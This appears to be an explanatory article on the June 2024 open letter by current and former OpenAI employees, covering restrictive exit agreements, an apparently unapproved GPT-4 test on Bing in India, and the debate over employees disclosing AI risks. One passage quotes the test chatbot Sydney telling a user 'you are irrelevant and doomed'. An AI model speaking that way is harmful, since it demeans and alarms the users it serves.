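# OpenAI insiders speaking collectively to The New York Times in June 2024

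## The exit agreements that kept former OpenAI staff silent

On 4 June 2024 The New York Times published warnings from a group of current and former employees of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. The group released an open letter the same day. Its members were whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. They made a collective press disclosure, which means they took shared concerns to a news organisation together, some under their own names and some anonymously. The former employees would have had far more to lose by speaking out a month earlier. For years OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and had told them that keeping their shares depended on it.

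OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab. According to Fortune (2024), its early staff came from AI research and safety work, while later hires came from product, sales and marketing. A nonprofit board still controlled the business in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees protested, Altman arranged to take most of them to Microsoft, and within about a week he was chief executive again (Hetzner, 2023). In mid-May 2024, two of the company's best-known researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned together. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had played a key part in Altman's dismissal. The two had led the Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems more capable than people. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), Leike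 publicly expressed doubts about the company's commitment to studying long-term risks, and the team ceased to exist. Outsiders wanted to know what had gone wrong, but almost no former employees would tell them.

### What each kind of contract forbids

Two kinds of promise kept former staff quiet. A nondisparagement clause forbids a person from criticising a company, even with true or public information. A confidentiality agreement forbids a person from revealing a company's non-public information, whether or not it reflects badly on the company.

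Suppose a former researcher reads Fortune's May 2024 report that OpenAI never gave the Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and she writes online that this was reckless. She breaks a nondisparagement clause but not a confidentiality agreement, because the information was already public. If she instead describes an unreleased model in admiring terms, she breaks only the confidentiality agreement. Criticism based on what she saw inside the company breaks both. A company can therefore drop its nondisparagement clauses and still use confidentiality agreements to restrict the criticism from which the public would learn most.

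Technology companies commonly ask new hires to sign confidentiality agreements. Surprisingly, OpenAI also asked staff to sign a second agreement when they left.

### How the exit paperwork worked

The pressure to stay silent came through pay. Equity, a share in a company, took the form of profit participation units at OpenAI, and it often made up most of what an employee expected to earn. Units vested once an employee had earned them under the schedule in the contract, and employees thought of vested units much like salary already in the bank.

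When someone left, OpenAI sent a letter saying that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep those units, according to hundreds of pages of company documents obtained by the news site Vox. In a release of claims, or general release, the departing employee usually just gives up the right to sue over things that happened in the job. OpenAI's release also contained a nondisparagement clause with no end date and required the signer to keep the agreement itself secret. In return, the company offered only the equity that the person had already earned.

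Most departing employees signed the termination papers. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days instead of sixty, which left little time to find a lawyer for a long and complex document with perhaps millions of dollars at stake. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative replied that the release had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

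Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that former employees could lose all their vested equity either by refusing to sign the exit agreement or by signing it and later breaking it. Someone who signed could, in principle, lose that equity over one critical remark made years later.

At least one person declined the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead told him that he might never be able to sell them. OpenAI was a private company, so its units did not trade on a stock exchange. Holders could turn them into cash mainly through a tender offer, a sale that the company runs and in which it decides who takes part. One such sale, in February 2024, valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If he did not sign, he would keep his units but, according to the new papers, would "not be eligible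 to participate in future tender events".

Excluding former employees from tender offers was arguably a stronger threat than cancelling their vested equity, because OpenAI only had to leave their names off a list instead of taking away something they could defend in court. The founding documents of the holding company that managed the equity gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part in tender offers. They also let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

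The agreements also barred signers from revealing that they existed, so outsiders could not tell a contented former employee from one who was forbidden to criticize the company. New recruits could not learn from their predecessors what they would be asked to sign when they left. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to say publicly that the company had released him from his nondisparagement clause in the spring of 2024. But the company's email released him only from that clause and a ban on soliciting staff, so he still could not reveal that he had ever agreed not to disparage OpenAI. Before saying anything publicly, he asked the personnel department for permission, and got it. He allowed that he might have been unusually cautious, but a less persistent person would have stayed quiet, even if nobody had intended to silence them.

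### How the agreements came to light

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the exit papers and told OpenAI he thought the policy was unethical. The company accepted his decision.

The first public hint of how much Kokotajlo had given up came in an online forum. A user called simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work might repay him some of it, and Kokotajlo answered that the equity would probably have been about 85% of his family's net worth, at least. When another reader asked what the percentage referred to, he confirmed that the family had given up $85 for every $15 it had left. Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site that followed his later interview with a Times podcast, puts the sum at about $1.7 million.

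He wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI in future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say and was a little scared of media attention. He also pointed out that he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, and had only declined to accept further restrictions.

On 17 May, three days after Sutskever and Leike left, Piper published her first report, which described the lifelong ban on criticism and the secrecy around it. Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said the provision should never have been in any document and that he was embarrassed by it: "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He added that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him and the company would fix it, which meant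 that each person had to approach the chief executive individually.

Piper's second report for Vox, on 22 May, cast doubt on the apology. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter with the sixty-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. The holding company's incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, contained several passages allowing OpenAI to take back equity or block its sale. Their last page had three signatures, all Altman's. OpenAI did not answer directly when Piper asked how the clauses had got there without Altman's knowing.

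The signatures show that the terms had passed through the top of the company. They don't prove that Altman knew how the personnel department was using the clauses, because executives do sign papers they have not read closely. In a message to staff that reached Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier. But exit papers from 29 April 2024, signed by Lightcap, still had the old terms. The threat to claw back vested equity was also not boilerplate that a busy executive might expect in any contract. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper it was "egregious and unusual".

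No one has contradicted Altman's other claim, that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity. It is a weaker defence than it sounds, because a company seldom has to carry out a threat when nearly everyone gives in to it.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it left open

On 22 May, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting. The next day, the company wrote to its former employees that it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release them from the clauses they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It also wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed.

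That last commitment meant that Kokotajlo kept his equity. Several accounts leave the opposite impression. A profile in TIME, for example, mentions a refusal "that would have cost him approximately $2 million in equity" but does not report the outcome. He resigned in April, so his sixty days could not have run out before the end of May, and OpenAI gave way on May 23. In June, Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented him for free, described the equity as restored. Still, when Kokotajlo refused, he had every reason to think the money was gone.

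The exception for mutual agreements affected who could speak. In a mutual agreement the company also promises not to disparage the person, so OpenAI could say it was not free to release only one side. People with such terms tend to be senior enough to negotiate their exits, and are also likely to know the most. Piper understood that Sutskever had such an agreement.

The emails also differed in wording, and the difference matters legally. OpenAI told Schlatter that it "is releasing" him from particular clauses. It told William Saunders, who left later and held equity, that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. A release ends an obligation, while a statement of intent leaves it in place, and the company's intent can change with its management or its lawyers. However, the email to Saunders covered the whole agreement, apparently including the secrecy term that had caused problems for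 Schlatter.

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who led the AI evaluation group METR, noticed another problem. Her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, and all she had was an informal email from OpenAI. In practice, after apologizing so publicly, OpenAI would have struggled to sue people for relying on its promise. But the promise did not cover every way the company could retaliate against people for speaking. Asked about tender offers, a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. That barely addressed the question, which was about people who refused to sign.

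### Whether the clauses would have held up

There is good reason to doubt that a court would have enforced the agreements. Contract law generally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering departing employees units they already owned in exchange for their silence. The company's best reply would have been that employees had agreed from the start to sign a general release when they left, so the units had never been unconditionally theirs. But the release also required lifelong silence, and someone who agrees in advance to sign a routine waiver of legal claims has not obviously agreed to that.

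Another objection was based on California law. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that the state treats vested options as wages, and that an employer cannot withhold wages until a worker signs a nondisparagement agreement. Barnes wrote that, according to legal advice she had since taken, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. These are the opinions of critics or their lawyers, and OpenAI withdrew the terms before any judge had ruled on them.

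Even an unenforceable clause can silence people, because a former employee could find out that it was void only by breaking it, waiting for OpenAI to act and then paying for a lawsuit against a company worth tens of billions of dollars, with most of the family's savings at stake. Lessig said that even after the reversal, his clients worried about their liability if they spoke.

It is harder to say how much of the silence the clauses caused. Barnes had signed, and she recalled that the risk of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. It had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity back, and she had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. Her concern was to be known for keeping her agreements, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. She thought nondisparagement clauses discouraged criticism less than confidentiality agreements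 and the companies' informal power over research collaborations or the careers of friends still inside. Kokotajlo's experience supports her view of confidentiality agreements. By June his equity was safe and no nondisparagement clause bound him. But when pressed on the Times podcast that month for specific examples of recklessness at OpenAI, he replied that details were "tricky" because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

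## What the group alleged and what it asked for

Kokotajlo had said a little more in Kevin Roose's story for The New York Times, which the NZ Herald reprinted. There he and other members of the group made a broad accusation, which he supported with one specific incident.

The group accused OpenAI of putting profits and growth first as it tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer program that could do anything a person can. Kokotajlo said the company was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February 2024, said he had not signed up for an attitude of putting things out into the world and fixing them afterwards.

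Kokotajlo complained mostly that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety", spending more time and resources on guarding against AI's risks and less on rushing to build better models. By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. When Kokotajlo resigned, he wrote to his team that he feared they were "rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". Only Kokotajlo described the conversation with Altman in the story. It is hard to show that a chief executive agreed and then did little, because a company of that size can always point to some safety work.

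In an earlier job he had expected AGI around 2050, but by June 2024 he put the chance of its arriving by 2027 at 50 per cent. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. These forecasts explain why the pace alarmed him so much, but they are not evidence about OpenAI's conduct. A reader who thought the danger far smaller could still object to a company that ignored its own safety checks. Bobby Allyn of NPR, who had talked to one member of the group, told Bennett and Hudgins of PBS that human extinction was "kind of a theoretical academic exercise at this point", but that the former employees also thought OpenAI was doing too little about existing harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

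OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She said employees had ways to express their concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. Her printed remarks did not address the talk with Altman or the claim that safety procedures had not slowed anything down. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced a new safety and security committee and said it had begun training its next flagship model.

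Two former insiders later gave testimony consistent with the group's allegations in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products, the Piedmont Exedra reported. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip a planned review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe this was true. Both testified under oath, but their testimony is partial because Musk owns a rival AI company and his lawyers chose which witnesses to call.

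### The Bing test in India

Kokotajlo's specific allegation concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021. They had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one would go through a review before its first release or deployment.

Kokotajlo told the Times that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling out the new version more widely.

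Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. But after the Times published the story, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The NZ Herald's reprint includes only the denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) includes both, but wrongly says the confirmation came after a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026.

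Signs of the test were public at the time. On 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a user of Microsoft's support forum, posted replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but noted that they resembled those Roose and others got from Bing in February 2023. The post fits Kokotajlo's account of strange behaviour, though it does not show which model produced the replies. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India.

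Later reporting also supports the charge that Microsoft went ahead without approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, lists the unapproved Indian test among the things Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board. According to Madhyamam, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker found that OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, told Farrow and Marantz that the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

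If that reporting is right, Microsoft, not OpenAI, skipped the review, but OpenAI did not pursue the matter and Altman did not tell the directors. That is a narrower failing than racing recklessly, but it is a good example of a safety procedure that did not slow anything down.

### Whether the charges were thin

Casey Newton, editor of the technology newsletter Platformer, wrote the same day in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. He counted one specific complaint, which Microsoft had denied. He also wrote that people who sign such letters "fail to connect high-level hand-wringing" to their companies' products and policy decisions.

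Newton's assessment was fair on 4 June, but it relied heavily on a denial that Microsoft later withdrew. He also described the complaint loosely, as the release of a new GPT-4 version without proper testing. Kokotajlo's complaint was that Microsoft had given real users access to the model without the required approval. This is the kind of link between a general fear and a particular decision that Newton wanted to see.

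Newton did offer the signers an excuse for not saying more, which was that their agreements forbade it. People with nothing to reveal could make the same excuse. But the one detail Kokotajlo did give, about the India test, largely held up, which is some reason to take the excuse seriously.

Kristian Hammond, who directs a centre for AI safety at Northwestern University, complained in *The Open Letter* that he had expected to read about bias, misinformation and the loss of control over AI systems, but had instead read about regulations and nondisclosure agreements. He thought the signers should speak up and accept the consequences, writing that "they can write books."

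The signers gave the dangers of AI a single sentence and offered no evidence for them, but professors and journalists can make the case about bias or extinction from published research. Employees can add knowledge of whether a company does the safety work it has promised, and their contracts cover that knowledge. Hammond's advice would also leave the public dependent on the few insiders who can afford to be sued.

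### The letter's argument

The open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, began with the premise that AI could bring great benefits but also serious harm, from deeper inequality to human extinction. Its signers noted that AI companies and governments had themselves acknowledged these risks.

The signers next argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can and cannot do, how well their protective measures work, and how likely various kinds of harm are. They said these companies also have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and they did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could change this. They named no company, but the obvious example was OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had tried and failed to dismiss Altman.

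Companies had only weak legal obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The signers therefore concluded that, as long as governments did not oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

The group said broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower protections did little to help, it argued, because they apply mainly to illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. Some signers also feared retaliation. Lessig told the Times that employees are "an important line of safety defence" and that punishing them for speaking would shut it down.

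The signers argued more convincingly that there was a problem than that their remedy would fix it. They said companies could not all be relied on to share information voluntarily, yet they asked companies to make voluntary commitments. Saunders partly answered this objection in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, where he called the commitments principles that "point to where we want laws and company policies to go". He thought outsiders should be able to tell whether a company was broadly keeping to them. Kokotajlo's group also wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry, and he told the Times that some "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" should be in charge.

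### The four principles

The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles. All four deal with what the letter calls "risk-related concerns," or worries about the dangers of AI, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other vested benefits.
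2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise risk-related concerns with those same bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
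4. The company will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers attached conditions to the fourth principle. They said employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily and, once a company has an adequate anonymous process, should try it before going public. Until such a process exists, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

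Saunders gave some detail using examples from an imaginary company. In a good version of the second principle, an anonymous report goes simultaneously to every director, to a regulator if the matter falls within its powers, and to a technical expert at a government body. In a bad version, the report goes by telephone to a single director, who can identify the caller and suppress an embarrassing report. Held said that OpenAI had an anonymous hotline, but that did not establish which version it resembled.

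He also distinguished trade secrets from confidential information more broadly. He used "trade secrets" and "intellectual property" to mean information about how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it. Confidential information also includes internal discussions and safety work that gives the company no competitive advantage. On his reading, the third principle lets employees tell the public confidential information that isn't a trade secret, and the fourth lets them, as a last resort, disclose any confidential information relevant to the concern.

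### The dispute over confidential information

The fourth principle drew the sharpest criticism, some of it from people who shared the signers' fears about AI. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly told the signers they were "making a serious error". Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced much of the exchange in *OpenAI #8*, a long commentary on the letter.

Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form. But he thought that releasing confidential information from frontier AI companies could be "outright dangerous", even with good intentions, and that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they saw fit. He wrote that it would have been enough to protect discussion of risk that didn't reveal confidential material.

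He also worried about trust. Employees who feared AI had long been free to say so publicly, with the support of company leaders, as long as they kept confidential information private. If safety researchers reserved the right to disclose it, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the researchers would lose their influence.

The letter's wording lends some support to the first objection. Nobody had defined an "adequate" process, and the signers did not say who decides when a process has failed. Since they thought adequate processes were lacking, the exception for companies without one would have applied immediately. If Saunders read the third principle correctly, Achiam's objection to the fourth applies to it too, because it lets employees publish confidential information without first trying another route.

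Achiam's picture of a tolerant workplace is harder to assess. Mowshowitz doubted that there was only one red line, and observed that current OpenAI employees did not talk in public as if they could express views like his. Achiam later sounded less sure. In October 2025, a small nonprofit accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics, and Fortune (2025) reported that he responded with a public thread that began "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He was by then the company's head of mission alignment, and he disclosed no secret in the thread.

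Hilton made the best case for going further than Achiam would allow. He argued that the public relies on voluntary promises from AI companies and has no good way of telling whether they keep them. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published plan for assessing dangerous capabilities in its models. He called it well drafted but said that the teams carrying it out might not get enough time to finish their work, and that an employee who saw this happen could tell only the company. He credited OpenAI with withdrawing a term under which staff dismissed for breaking confidentiality could lose vested equity, though the company could still dismiss staff for such breaches and sue them for damages.

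Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee who signed, answered the charge of carte blanche by saying the fourth principle was meant to get companies to build an internal process that people would use. If the process is fair and responsive, Saunders wrote, employees should never need to go public. The threat of publicity gives a company a reason to build the process properly. A company that faced no penalty for breaking its promise might just set up another hotline that nobody trusts.

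Amanda Askell of Anthropic, a rival AI company, also discussed the point about trust. She wrote that colleagues had asked for her view of ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she might delay or stop one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is a good reply to the claim that product teams shut out anyone who might object. It is less useful on the question of disclosure, because she was describing objections made inside the company. People may welcome a colleague who argues against a launch but be wary of one who might take the argument to a newspaper.

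Mowshowitz took a position between the two sides. He rejected the description of the letter as carte blanche and thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, though he wished the signers luck with the third. He thought the fourth went too far. He argued that people should break some rules only in an extreme emergency and then accept the consequences, which he described as "a duty to warn, rather than a right to warn". He could accept dismissal as a consequence, but thought that, at a minimum, nobody should be sued or blacklisted for sounding the alarm. He would have preferred a regulator that could receive the information in confidence.

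### A safety test cut short

Suppose a company has publicly promised four weeks of safety testing before each release. A researcher learns that managers stopped the tests on a new model after one week to meet a launch date. No law requires the tests, so ordinary whistleblower protections do not help her, and her confidentiality agreement covers what she knows.

Under Achiam's narrower policy, she could protest to her managers and say publicly that AI companies should not rush their tests. She could not say that her own company had just done so, and outsiders would still believe the tests had taken four weeks. His fear of dangerous disclosures hardly applies here, because knowing the length of a test does not help anyone copy or misuse a model. His worry about individual judgement does apply, because another team may have finished the tests without her knowledge, or earlier results may have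 made them unnecessary. If she posts what she knows straight away, the company may have to publish more confidential material to correct her.

Mowshowitz would have the employee report to an authority that can keep the information confidential, and go public only if she thinks the matter is serious enough to lose her job over. With no sign that the model is dangerous, one shortened test probably isn't serious enough. His rule would protect confidential information well, but without a regulator to receive such reports, the public would seldom hear about broken promises until one had serious consequences.

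Under the letter's principles, she would first use the anonymous process if the company had an adequate one. The independent organisation could ask the managers for their side before anything became public, which would address much of Achiam's worry about her judgement. In Saunders's example, an employee waits thirty days for a response and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible. That is too long if the launch is ten days away, and the signers did not provide for urgent cases. If the company has no adequate process, she can go to the press at once, before anyone has checked whether she is right.

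## Speaking to the press as a group: what it protects and what it risks

Kokotajlo and his colleagues went to The New York Times together, so their story did not rest on one person's word against the company's. They also combined several older forms of protest, each with its own strengths and dangers.

### How it differs from other ways of speaking out

A named whistleblower who speaks alone can decide what to say without anyone else's agreement. Frances Haugen, for example, accused Facebook of putting profits ahead of safety and supported her charges with leaked internal documents. But a lone whistleblower bears all the legal risk, and the company has only one person to discredit.

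Someone who leaks anonymously keeps her job as long as the reporter keeps her identity secret, but readers cannot judge how she got her information or what she wants.

A report to a regulator keeps trade secrets out of print and is the route the law protects best, but it needs an official with the power to act. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, written a year after the letter, Bullock and Arnold (2025) described the US government's powers to gather information about AI as "almost nonexistent".

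Employees who sign a petition ask management for something and usually reveal nothing new. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff signed one threatening to quit unless Altman returned. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team who did not sign, later said there had been pressure to sign. A long list of signatures is weak evidence of what employees think when signing is safer than refusing.

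The June 2024 letter was a petition, but it became a collective press disclosure because its signers published it alongside interviews in which some of them made accusations under their own names.

### How the group came together

Kokotajlo organised the group with Daniel Ziegler, who had worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021 and helped develop techniques later used in ChatGPT. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that little is publicly known about how they recruited the others.

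After Vox's first report on the exit agreements, the lawyer Lawrence Lessig offered Kokotajlo his services for free. When other people got in touch, Kokotajlo told them that if they felt as he did, "here's a good lawyer". Lessig told Gazetteer SF that by mid-June he had fifteen clients among former OpenAI employees, five more than a week earlier. Only seven former OpenAI employees signed the letter, so at least eight of his clients had not signed it, even anonymously.

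Lessig could tell the insiders what their contracts allowed before they spoke publicly. He also said he was examining "every legal option", including suing OpenAI, which gave the company a reason to hesitate before acting against any one of them.

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo, Ziegler, Saunders, Hilton and Carroll Wainwright, who had all left the company, signed by name. Two other former employees and four current ones signed anonymously. The other two signatories, both named, were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The Times story, as reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes a group of nine current and former OpenAI employees, two fewer than the letter lists. Perhaps two people signed late, or signed without joining the group that dealt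 with the newspaper.

Three eminent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. They could vouch for the seriousness of the danger but not for what had happened inside OpenAI.

### What the arrangement gained and cost

Thirteen people are harder to dismiss than one disgruntled researcher, but each signer can corroborate only what they know. The OpenAI signers could speak from experience about the company's contracts. The allegation about the Bing test still had a single named source, who had heard it from others. The signers also weren't fully independent of one another. The Times noted that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has become concerned with existential threats from AI, and a sceptic could see all thirteen as members of one faction.

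The named former employees could give interviews and respond to the company. When OpenAI defended its record, Ziegler told CNN that outsiders found it very hard to tell how seriously the company took its commitments on safety testing. The unnamed employees provided evidence, which Ziegler could not, that people still at OpenAI shared the complaint.

Nanda wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, and that he particularly wanted to show that the letter "was not just about singling out OpenAI". His signature made it harder to treat the letter as a grudge against OpenAI, although most of the coverage was still about the company.

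The New York Times brought the insiders readers and put their charges to the companies. It published Microsoft's denial about Bing, which the company later withdrew, because a reporter had asked. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, studied frauds in large US companies and found that The Wall Street Journal or The New York Times had published ten of the eleven that daily news outlets exposed. They suggested that perhaps only such papers have the credibility, or perhaps insiders tip off only the most prestigious ones. But the Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, as its story disclosed, which gave anyone inclined to doubt the story a reason to do so.

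A shared letter can include only what every signer accepts. Nanda could hardly have vouched for a charge about OpenAI's safety board, and a current employee might have revealed her identity by adding a detail few people knew. Newton's complaint in Platformer about "opaque open letters" is partly about this limit. The group partly avoided the problem by putting its general demands in the letter and leaving the specifics to interviews, where Kokotajlo alone answered for them.

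The anonymous signers took a different risk, which was that OpenAI might identify them. OpenAI could see from the letter that exactly four of its current employees had signed. The pool of possible signers was small. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that at most a few hundred staff worked directly on better algorithms. The company could narrow the pool further by asking who had been close to the five former employees who signed by name, or who had raised similar objections at work.

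### What each person risked

The signers stood in very different positions.

| Signer | Dismissal | Equity | Lawsuit | Informal exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaver who refused the exit agreement (Kokotajlo) | None, having resigned | OpenAI had promised not to cancel vested units, but still controlled their sale | Possible for revealing confidential information | Possible |
| Leaver who signed and whom OpenAI then released (Saunders) | None, having left | The same | The same, plus an exit agreement that OpenAI said only that it did not intend to enforce | Possible |
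| Anonymous current OpenAI employee | Serious, if identified | Could lose unvested units along with the job | Possible, if identified | Likely even on suspicion |
| Nanda | Possible, but he had accused his employer of nothing | No dependence on OpenAI's tender offers | Slight, as he revealed nothing | Slight |

Even after the May promises, OpenAI's control over equity sales remained a threat to former employees. CNBC reported that at least two tender offers capped former employees' sales at $2 million and current employees' at $10 million. The company's documents also allowed it to buy out a former employee at "fair market value" whenever it chose. OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell for nothing. Still, a former employee with several million dollars in units had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the company.

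The current employees had a recent reason to fear dismissal. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner gave his side on the Dwarkesh Podcast on the day the letter came out.

By his account, he wrote an internal memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key algorithms. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The personnel department gave him a formal warning for sending it, and someone there told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

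In spring 2024 a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AI, whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI, and what he had done during the attempt to remove Altman. The company then searched his digital records and found a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, which it called a leak. He said he had removed the sensitive part first and that sharing safety ideas this way was normal at OpenAI. He also said the company told him that the earlier warning was why "this is a firing and not a warning". He was about to receive his first equity, worth close to a million dollars, and OpenAI offered it to him if he signed the exit papers, but he refused.

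OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In July a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, disputed the central claim, saying that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). That story confirmed that there had been a breach but left the motive for the firing unsettled, and Aschenbrenner admitted that he had not always been diplomatic and had annoyed people. Whatever the motive, a current employee deciding whether to sign could see that he had gone to the company's own board, not to a newspaper, and that the company had later searched his files.

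Beth Barnes thought companies' informal power silenced researchers more than nondisparagement clauses did. A company might become less willing to do joint research with a critic, make life harder for her friends on the staff, apply its confidentiality rules to her more strictly, or lie to other employees about her conduct. Barnes added that researchers often prefer to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners, which keeps them quiet even without pressure from the company. Acting as a group does little against these informal pressures, because companies don't announce them and critics can seldom prove them. A larger group also has more friends inside the company who could face retaliation.

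### How often companies retaliate

Nobody has measured how often AI companies punish staff who speak out. The closest figures are for employees who exposed fraud. Dyck and colleagues found 27 such cases. In 37 per cent of them the employee hid their identity, which left 17 who were named. Fourteen of the 17 (82 per cent) were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The danger may be greater, because the researchers could study only people who had decided that speaking was worth the risk.

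Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied a much larger group, employees who sued companies for defrauding the US government. More than a third of the cases included a firing, and the employee reported no retaliation in only 21 per cent. These figures come from the employees' own lawsuits, so they may overstate the retaliation. The longer-term effects were milder. Among 89 whistleblowers whose careers the researchers could trace online, the average person found a new job within about a year, and 52 per cent of those jobs were as good as the old one or better. Income fell by up to 8.6 per cent, about $6,500 a year, while the expected reward was roughly $140,000.

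The OpenAI signers could expect no reward, and they were not reporting fraud. Most of those who gave their names no longer had a job there to lose. The figures apply best to the four current employees, all of whom stayed anonymous. Neither study compared people who spoke alone with people who spoke in groups, so the idea that speaking as a group protects people is plausible but untested.

### What US law protected in June 2024

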